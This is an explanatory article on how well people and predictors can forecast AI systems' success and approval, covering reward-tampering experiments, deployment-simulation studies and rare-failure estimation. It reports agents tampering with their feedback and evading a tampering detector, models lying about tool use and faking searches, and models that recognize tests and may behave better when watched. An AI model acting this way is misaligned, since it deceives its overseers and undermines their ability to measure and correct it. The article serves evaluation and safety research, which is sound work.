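Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, and the agent could move the blocks. An agent with standard training tampered with them in 78% of episodes. Training on approval of each action reduced this to 18%, and adding decoupling reduced it to 6%. An agent trained with rewards it couldn't alter also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from rewarding the agent only for approval of each action, which removes the incentive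 to set up later chances to tamper. Adding a tampering detector to standard training didn't help, because the agent learned to get around it and tampered in 84% of episodes.

A trained network provided accurate ratings in these experiments. Human evaluators would find the task harder because they'd have to judge actions that the system didn't take. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about distortion too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings. An answer with invented statistics is similar, since the statistics make people rate that answer more highly.

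A comparison of two systems could borrow the idea by having people rate answers from conversations they took no part in. That would keep one system's flattery from putting its evaluators in a better mood. It wouldn't have protected the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, who never talked with the model. The answers themselves misled them.

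## Predictability and capability

Training also makes systems more capable, and a more capable system may be harder to predict even if nobody trained it to win approval. This depends partly on what someone is trying to predict. They may be sure that a system's result will be correct with no idea what the system will do. They may also be sure of this without knowing whether people will approve of the result.

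### Predicting the move and predicting the win

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance, though they still knew it would try to win.

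The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue. In each position, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast of the result differs. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found something the observer missed, and its chances of winning look better than before, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

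Suppose the observer can't tell the moves apart and gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. The log loss on the next move is then 3.0 for both programs. If Deep Blue wins 99% of its games and the observer knows this, the log loss on the result is only 0.06. RandomBlue, which now plays at random, would lose almost every game against a decent player, so its results would be about as easy to predict. The log losses alone wouldn't show which program was stronger.

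The argument also applies only to people making predictions without a machine's help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that the programmers lose the ability to predict exact moves "without machine aid". Someone with a second copy of a program that doesn't use chance could run it to see every move in advance.

People can find an AI system's actions hard to predict for reasons other than its superior skill. In a laboratory experiment described in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately, on average, than an AI system's. They assumed to about the same degree that the AI and other people would choose as they themselves would. That assumption is probably more accurate for other people because people have more in common with each other than with an AI.

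### When a predictable success wins approval

Human approval of a capable system's behavior is easy to predict when the predictor knows what the evaluators want and the evaluators can check whether they got it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program run in under a second without changing its output. If the agent nearly always succeeds, and the user can time the program and compare the outputs, a prediction that the user will approve will nearly always be right, even if nobody can predict how the agent will speed up the program.

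When a city asks an AI system for a ten-year plan to reduce loneliness, people disagree about what the plan should achieve, and nobody can see the results before judging it. Their approval then depends on whether the plan looks sensible, and an original plan may look worse than a familiar one. Approval of a more capable system could be harder to predict here, because the system would have more ideas that its evaluators hadn't considered.

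In many requests, either the predictor knows what the person wants or the person can quickly check the result, but not both. A patient who wants to avoid a heart attack has a clear goal but can't check for years whether the advice worked. A company that orders a logo can see the result at once, but the predictor may not know the company's taste. A more capable system could make approval of the logo easier to predict if it is better at working out what the company likes.

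Even when both conditions hold, predictable approval reflects only what people check. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an online explainer, warns that people who can't foresee a superintelligent system's actions also can't foresee the harmful side effects of those actions. The coding agent might speed up the program by removing a security check. If the user only timed the program and compared its outputs, their approval would be just as predictable.

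This problem is easy to overlook in chess because a chess program can affect so little. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. An agent with access to a company's servers can do much more damage outside its task.

### How well people forecast success

Correctness is easier to study than approval because researchers can check forecasts against an answer key. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult in the study's sample. It failed about as often on questions that people found easy as on those they found hard.

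Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of success on ten questions each. The estimates averaged 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, while its real success rate hardly varied.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an average Brier score of about 0.25 for the participants, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.15 by answering 80%, their average estimate, every time. Overconfidence contributed to their worse score, since 43% of their estimates were exactly 100%. If ChatGPT failed on 18% of those questions, as it did overall, these estimates alone added about 0.08 to the average score.

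Forecasts of people's results explained 39% of the variation, while forecasts of ChatGPT's results explained 0.2%. This comparison exaggerates the difference in predictability because the human result for each question was the share of many test-takers who got it right, which is easier to predict than whether ChatGPT was right on a single attempt.

How a system is presented can also change what people expect of it. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 questions either to a person or to an AI and see whether each answer was right. The person did better on the easy questions and the AI did better on the hard ones, so the best policy was to divide the work. But 34% of participants ended up giving the AI every question when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a black box. If human forecasters compared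 two systems, one could therefore look more predictable because of its interface.

Unusual mistakes mislead people as well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some answers from a parenting chatbot that had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but some contained mistakes that a reasonable person might make. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. The chatbot was usually helpful, so the parents inferred too much about its other answers from a strange mistake.

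None of these experiments compares people's forecasts for weaker and stronger systems, but two studies from 2024 suggest that the forecasts get worse as models improve. Vafa and others examined what people infer from a model's earlier answers. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' summary, people overestimated how well the model would do next, especially when the model was large and the stakes were high. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people who saw how a model did in mathematics drew conclusions about how it would do in physics but not in literature.

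The other study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* by Zhou and others, found that questions people consider difficult also tend to be difficult for language models. People could use this to decide which answers to distrust, but they did so poorly. One reason may be that a model could answer hard questions correctly and still fail easy ones in the same subject. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a possible remedy, which is to penalize mistakes on easy tasks more heavily in training, so that failures happen where people expect them.

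That link between human and machine difficulty barely appeared in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics questions, so it must depend on the tasks and the model. People may also form too simple a picture of a system's abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Raw error can still fall as systems improve, even if forecasting gets no better. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard on the mathematics questions. The table's success rates for these two models are estimates from the published regression results.

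| Model | Success rate | Variation in success explained by human difficulty | Brier score of always predicting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | about 65% | 2.3% | about 0.23 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 82% | 0.2% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 | about 95% | 0.9% | about 0.05 |

The last column falls by almost four-fifths from Bard to GPT-4, although this predictor never reads a question.

### How well an outside predictor does

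A predictor trained on a model's past results doesn't have to assume that the model finds the same things difficult as people do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built the one mentioned earlier that uses ratings of 18 abilities. It is called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) and works in three steps:

1. An automated process rates how much each question demands of each ability, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.
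2. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns from a model's past results which demands lead to failure.
3. The random forest reads the ratings for a new question and estimates the model's chance of answering it correctly.

The researchers tested 15 language models on 63 tasks. The next table gives results for seven of them. An AUROC of 0.5 again means guessing, and "new tasks" are ones that weren't in the predictor's training data.

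| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Brier score of always predicting the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10.2% | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4% | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.8% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.20 |
| o1-mini | 77.0% | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.18 |
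| o1 | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.13 |

The predictor separated successes from failures better for GPT-4o than for the much weaker Babbage-002. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.84 on both familiar and new tasks. But o1, the most accurate model, had a lower AUROC than GPT-4o.

This may partly reflect how well the questions suited each model. A weak model's few successes may be mostly unpredictable lucky guesses. Few questions are clearly too hard for a very strong model, so its failures are harder to predict. For a model in between, many questions are plainly too hard or plainly easy. With harder questions, o1 might have had a higher AUROC.

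Ranking the models by raw error would give a different order. Always predicting Babbage-002's accuracy gives a low Brier score because the model nearly always fails. Raw error favored the assistant that refused everything for the same reason. To get GPT-4o's Brier score below Babbage-002's baseline, the predictor would have to remove 55% of the error left by always predicting GPT-4o's accuracy. Calibration was also slightly worse for o1, the strongest model. On new tasks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 3.3 percentage points for o1 and 0.7 for Babbage-002.

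*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a study of four GPT-3 models that had to reformat data. The results show how easily raw error can suggest a trend. The skill scores below are calculated from the reported Brier scores and success rates.

| Model size (parameters) | Success rate | Outside predictor: Brier score | Outside predictor: skill | Model's own confidence: Brier score | Model's own confidence: skill |
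|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 52.4% | 0.144 | 0.42 | 0.122 | 0.51 |
| 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 0.141 | 0.42 | 0.116 | 0.52 |
| 6.7 billion | 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.45 | 0.108 | 0.54 |
| 175 billion | 68.9% | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.096 | 0.55 |

The outside predictor's Brier score improved with every increase in model size, but only because larger models succeeded more often. Its skill was the same for the largest model as for the smallest. The models' own confidence became a little more informative as size increased.

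Whether capable systems are harder to predict depends on the method of prediction, so these results don't support a general rule. People seem to forecast larger models badly, while ADeLe did better on most of the stronger models than on the weakest ones. Nobody gave people and ADeLe the same questions about the same models, so the size of the difference between them is unknown. GPT-4o and o1 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and ADeLe predicts correctness rather than approval.

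### Stronger systems get harder work

A fixed set of tasks can make a stronger system look more predictable than it will be in use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes research on agents that carry out long software and cybersecurity tasks. Their chance of success falls smoothly as the time a human expert would need for the task increases, roughly as expected if an agent can fail at every step.

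Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step and another has a 0.1% chance. On tasks of 69 steps, the first succeeds half the time and the second 93% of the time. A predictor given these rates has a Brier score of 0.25 for the weaker agent and 0.06 for the stronger one. But if people give the stronger agent tasks of 693 steps, it succeeds half the time, and the predictor's Brier score for it rises to 0.25.

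The stronger agent is still more useful, and on the original tasks it is more reliable and easier to predict. An evaluator who compares the two agents in ordinary use would miss this, because each would be given tasks near the limit of its ability. Running both agents on the same tasks, including short and long ones, would show the difference.

### When the system is right and the evaluators are wrong

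As systems improve, a larger share of the answers that people reject will be correct. Suppose evaluators judge answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with their own answers, 5% of which are wrong. Three of the systems below make mistakes independently of the evaluators' mistakes, and the fourth always gives the evaluators' answer. The predictor has each system's approval rate but can't identify which answers people will reject.

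| System | Answers approved | Share of rejected answers that were correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 20% of questions | 77% | 17% | 0.18 |
| Wrong on 2% of questions | 93% | 72% | 0.06 |
| Never wrong | 95% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Repeats the evaluators' answers, wrong on 5% | 100% | No rejected answers | 0 |

When a system goes from being wrong 20% of the time to 2%, the prediction error falls because the system agrees with the evaluators more often. But a system that makes no mistakes has a higher prediction error than one that repeats all of the evaluators' mistakes. If developers corrected those mistakes in the second system, it would become more accurate, but evaluators would approve of it less and their approval would be harder to predict.

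A chess commentator who rated Deep Blue's moves as they were played could penalize it in the same way. The lowest ratings might go to moves that were better than any the commentator had considered. Waiting until the end of the game to rate them would correct this, but many questions never have an outcome to check the answers against.

A better predictor can remove the prediction error without removing the unfairness. If all the evaluators' mistakes are about one topic, the predictor can learn to predict rejections on that topic. The Brier score for the flawless system then falls to 0, even though people still reject 50 correct answers.

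The evaluator can reduce the problem by having experts recheck the rejected answers with more time and better sources. For the flawless system, that is only 50 answers. The experts also need to recheck some approved answers, because all of the fourth system's mistakes are among them. A random sample of 100 of that system's approved answers would contain about five mistakes.

### Comparing systems of equal ability

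Capability affects both the approval rate and the kind of mistakes a system makes. One way to separate capability from predictability is to compare systems that succeed about equally often on the same tasks. In the ADeLe results, for example, Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had accuracies of 68.3% and 69.8%, but the predictor's AUROC was about 0.04 higher for Llama on both familiar and new tasks. Llama was also easier to predict with two other types of predictor, by 0.03 to 0.04.

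The same thing happened with two smaller models. Llama-3.2-3B was right 37.8% of the time and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 35.3%, and Llama again had the higher AUROC with every predictor on both sets of tasks. The published tables give no confidence intervals, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. The result suggests that models of similar ability can differ in how predictable their success is. The cause could be how the models learned or which features the predictors used.

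The best-known example of this comparison comes from the Animal-AI Olympics. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) analyzed how 68 agents did on 99 simple tasks that involved reaching a reward in an open arena. For each agent, they drew a grid with the reward's size on one axis and its distance on the other, and colored each cell by the agent's success rate. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across the grid.

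Burnell and colleagues describe the two agents' success rates as similar and suggest that Juohmaru may be the better one to deploy. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which shares several authors with their paper, describes Sparklemotion as more accurate. If the success rates were similar, Juohmaru's predictability is a clear advantage. If Sparklemotion was noticeably more accurate, choosing Juohmaru means accepting more failures in exchange for being better able to predict them.

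Sparklemotion may also be more predictable than its grid suggests. It was relatively good at reaching rewards on its left and bad at reaching those on its right, although Burnell and colleagues had expected the reward's side of the arena to make no difference. Someone who knew this could forecast its failures better than someone who knew only the reward's size and distance. Evaluators should therefore look for such odd weaknesses before concluding that a system fails at random.

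Whether two systems count as equally able also depends on the choice of tasks. Burnell and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes half of 100 navigation trials. If an evaluator adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent passes them all, its success rate rises to 95% although it hasn't become any better at navigating. They suggest averaging the success rates of the cells in the grid instead, so that adding more trials of one kind doesn't change the result.

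The mix of easy and hard questions can matter a lot. In Dreyfuss and Raux's assignment experiment, people answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while ChatGPT answered 66% of both correctly. If 78% of a test's questions were easy, people and ChatGPT would both have an overall success rate of 66%, but a predictor that knew which questions were easy would have a skill of 0.23 for people and 0 for ChatGPT. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, ChatGPT's success rate would be 15 points higher than people's.

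When matching systems by success rate, it is safer to choose the questions using one set of results and compare the systems on another. If an evaluator instead discards questions until the success rates are equal, some of the remaining successes will be luck, and the match could disappear when the systems answer again.

### Plotting success and predictability together

Often no two systems match closely enough. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests plotting each system's success rate against its predictability and looking for the systems that no other system beats on both. Of the 15 models in the ADeLe results, only o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o remain. The same three remain whichever of the three types of predictor is used, on both familiar and new tasks.

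Of those three, o1 has the highest accuracy and GPT-4o has the highest AUROC, so the plot doesn't show which is best. The choice depends on what an operator does with the forecasts. If nobody can refuse a question or pass it to someone else, the forecasts don't help and o1 is the best choice.

Refusing questions probably wouldn't change that. GPT-4o's failures are slightly easier to foresee than o1's, but it has almost twice as many of them. If an operator refused the 30% of questions with the lowest forecasts, the AUROC figures for familiar tasks imply that o1 would be wrong on about 5% of the remaining questions and GPT-4o on about 12%. This estimate assumes that the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow normal curves with equal spread.

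## Forecasts for new deployments and rare failures

Premise 3 of the argument is that a predictor that is accurate in testing stays accurate in deployment. A company about to release a model needs forecasts for conversations that haven't happened yet. OpenAI checked some of its own forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Its researchers replay earlier ChatGPT conversations using the new model, estimate how often it will misbehave, and compare the estimates with real use after release.

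An AI grader decides what counts as misbehavior, so the method forecasts the grader's judgments as a proxy for human disapproval. The grader can read the model's reasoning, so it may flag things that users never notice, such as a search that the model faked. It may also accept answers that users dislike.

### How deployment simulation works

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They keep each one up to a message from the user and delete everything after it.
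2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each known kind of misbehavior, a grader built on GPT-5 Thinking counts the replies that show it. Their share of all replies is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

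The study covered 20 kinds of misbehavior and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Each forecast is a single rate for the whole deployment, so it can help a company decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't show an operator which requests to refuse.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

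A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. Per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, graders flagged fabricated facts 322 times and unsafe answers about self-harm roughly 4 times. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

Forecasting changes is harder. The researchers compared the simulation with an older OpenAI test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the older set did so in 7. Three of the older set's six misses were ties, because no model had failed any of its extremism prompts. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was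 right in 20 of 27 cases and the older set in 16.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation showed no overall gain in accuracy over assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a company can't rely on the forecasts only for those.

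The researchers had registered this test in advance. They filed forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The revised forecasts gave p = 0.20. The researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this error raised p to 0.66.

The table gives four of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

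| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. It predicted a fall of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled.

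Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterward that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. But this is a single, fairly common behavior, so it shows little about how well the audit would find rarer ones.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation is unrealistic or because users ask the new model for different things. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* separates these causes by using GPT-5.4 to replay two sets of conversations, its own and GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain the same requests as its real use, so any difference between the replayed and actual rates, apart from sampling noise, comes from the simulation. The difference between the rates in the two replays shows the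 effect of different requests.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat a command that deletes files on a live system, so another model has to make up the tool's response. The researchers tested such simulations on OpenAI employees' coding sessions by showing a model a real session and a simulated one and asking which was real. At first, the model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool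 responses and read-only versions of online services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers could run other companies' models on the same conversations, but nobody has yet checked whether the forecasts would hold for those models.

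### Why average error hides rare disasters

Suppose an approval predictor is almost certain that people will approve of each of an agent's 100,000 actions, and one of those actions destroys a hospital's records. That wrong forecast receives a penalty of about 1, which adds 0.00001 to the average Brier score. If the scores for individual actions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√100,000 ≈ 0.0006, about 60 times as large. The average score therefore couldn't distinguish an agent that destroyed the records from one that didn't.

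Log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. The forecasting error on calculator hacking raises the expected Brier score by 0.03% and the expected log loss by 23%, compared with a forecast of the true rate. But neither score accounts for how harmful a failure is, so an evaluator should count severe failures separately.

Counting them works only if some occur during testing. If a system fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is

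$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ cases falls to 5% when $np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, where $p$ is the failure rate. So if a test of $n$ cases has no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases tested without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures at that rate in 1 billion messages |
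|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

The rule assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that the evaluator notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the highest possible failure rate doubles.

An audit needs more than one example of an unknown problem to detect it. OpenAI's researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehavior. By the rule of three, this would rule out rates above 0.4 per 100,000. They claimed to rule out only rates above 2.86 per 100,000, because they assumed the audit needed at least ten examples to detect a problem and allowed for up to ten different new problems.

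OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't shown

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. Researchers can estimate how close each request comes to causing such an event without waiting for one to occur. Because a model's answers vary, a request that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one if it is repeated thousands of times.

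In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each test request and studied how the highest value grows with the number of requests. If $p$ is the highest probability expected among $n$ requests, their method assumes that $-\ln(-\ln p)$ rises linearly with $\ln n$. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest test requests and extended it to larger $n$.

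For example, suppose the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.1% among 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability is about 0.6% among 10,000 requests and 2% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 requests, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For most tests, they measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which is quicker than judging whole answers. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, so it can't account for new kinds of attack.

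Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of any harmful answer to a given request. They altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it and sampled answers from that version. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

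Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and unsafe versions, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing answers from the original model.

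Repeated sampling can change a safety comparison. Angell and colleagues gave several small models 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Phi-4 1.0%. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

Harmless-looking changes in wording also mattered. When a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was reworded to ask about ways to "belittle" someone, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test that uses only one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

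Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. They split the requests at random, so most of the unseen requests were probably rewordings of ones in the 30%. That makes their risk easier to forecast than the risk of new kinds of requests. The method also requires access to a model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

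Scoring forecasts of rare events also takes care. If the true rate is 1 in a million, forecasts of 0 and of 2 in a million have the same squared error, but only the forecast of 0 implies the failure can't happen. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a proper scoring rule that lets evaluators choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In their tests on very small models, the best method depended on this choice. With strong penalties for underestimates, a method that tended to overestimate the risk could beat a more accurate one.

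### Models that recognize a test

Forecasts based on tests would be too optimistic for a model that behaves better in tests than in use. Suppose people disapprove of 1% of system C's answers in tests and 5% in use, and of 3% of system D's answers in both. A predictor that has learned the test rates has a Brier score of about 0.01 for C and 0.03 for D in tests. In use, its score for C rises to about 0.05 while its score for D stays the same, so C becomes the less predictable system.

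Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues a model could use to recognize a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares three signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2. The last two columns cover older tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) and reward hacking (using tricks to get a better score).

| Sign of test recognition | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
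|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about oversight of its behavior | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and these could look less natural to it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that how much a conversation looks like a test depends partly on which model wrote it. To every model in this experiment, conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use. The differences between model families remained even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages. If an evaluator replays one company's conversations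 with several companies' models, some models may therefore recognize the test more easily than others.

Newer models are also better at telling tests from real use. Across the 12 models Li and colleagues tested, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older closed models.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't always change its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, where the gap is the difference in how often a model goes along with requests in two settings. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning about being tested can reduce a model's covert actions, and that removing such reasoning can increase them. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect separately for each model they compare.

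### Changes after release

Forecasts can also go out of date. OpenAI's researchers found that, for the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers had used conversations from a long period, and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better. But even recent conversations can't show what people will ask for once a new model lets them do something new.

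Human approval can change even if the requests and the answers stay the same. Suppose users approve of 90% of an assistant's answers at launch, but after a year of using better assistants they approve of only 80%. If a predictor still gives every answer a 90% chance of approval, its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.17. Updating the forecast to 80% would lower the score only to 0.16, because most of the increase comes from the lower approval rate.

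An AI grader with fixed instructions would miss a change in users' expectations, since it applies the same standard throughout. Its labels are therefore convenient for comparing releases but weak evidence of what users now think. To check for a change, an evaluator can ask current users to judge a sample of answers from launch. If they approve of fewer answers than users did at launch, expectations have probably risen.

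### Comparing one release with the next

Replaying the same conversations with two models avoids some of these problems, because any flaw in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 this way, using past GPT-5.5 conversations. It forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but 40% more disallowed sexual content and roughly 40% fewer disallowed answers about mental health. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons. With ten categories, that would produce about one false alarm on average, so either change could be due to chance.

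The simulation had also become more realistic. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had described the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but the software had since changed too much for OpenAI to check them fairly. Keeping a copy of the old software to rerun after release would avoid this problem.

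For coding agents, Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability, or how much a monitor can learn from its reasoning, has decreased. If the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehavior becoming harder to detect.

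These comparisons use the forecast rates, as a company would when deciding on a release. The proposal is to compare the forecast errors instead. The published results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 allow a rough test of it on the nine categories of disallowed content that the researchers tracked for all three.

| Release | Direction of change predicted | Median error of the forecasts | Actual flags per 100,000 replies |
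|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 1.4 times | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 1.9 times | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 1.5 times | 274 |

GPT-5.2 was the hardest of the three to forecast but had the fewest flags, the opposite of what the proposal would suggest. Three releases are too few to establish a pattern, and the totals count a mild insult the same as help with a violent crime. Each forecast also used a different set of conversations, so the errors can't be compared fairly.

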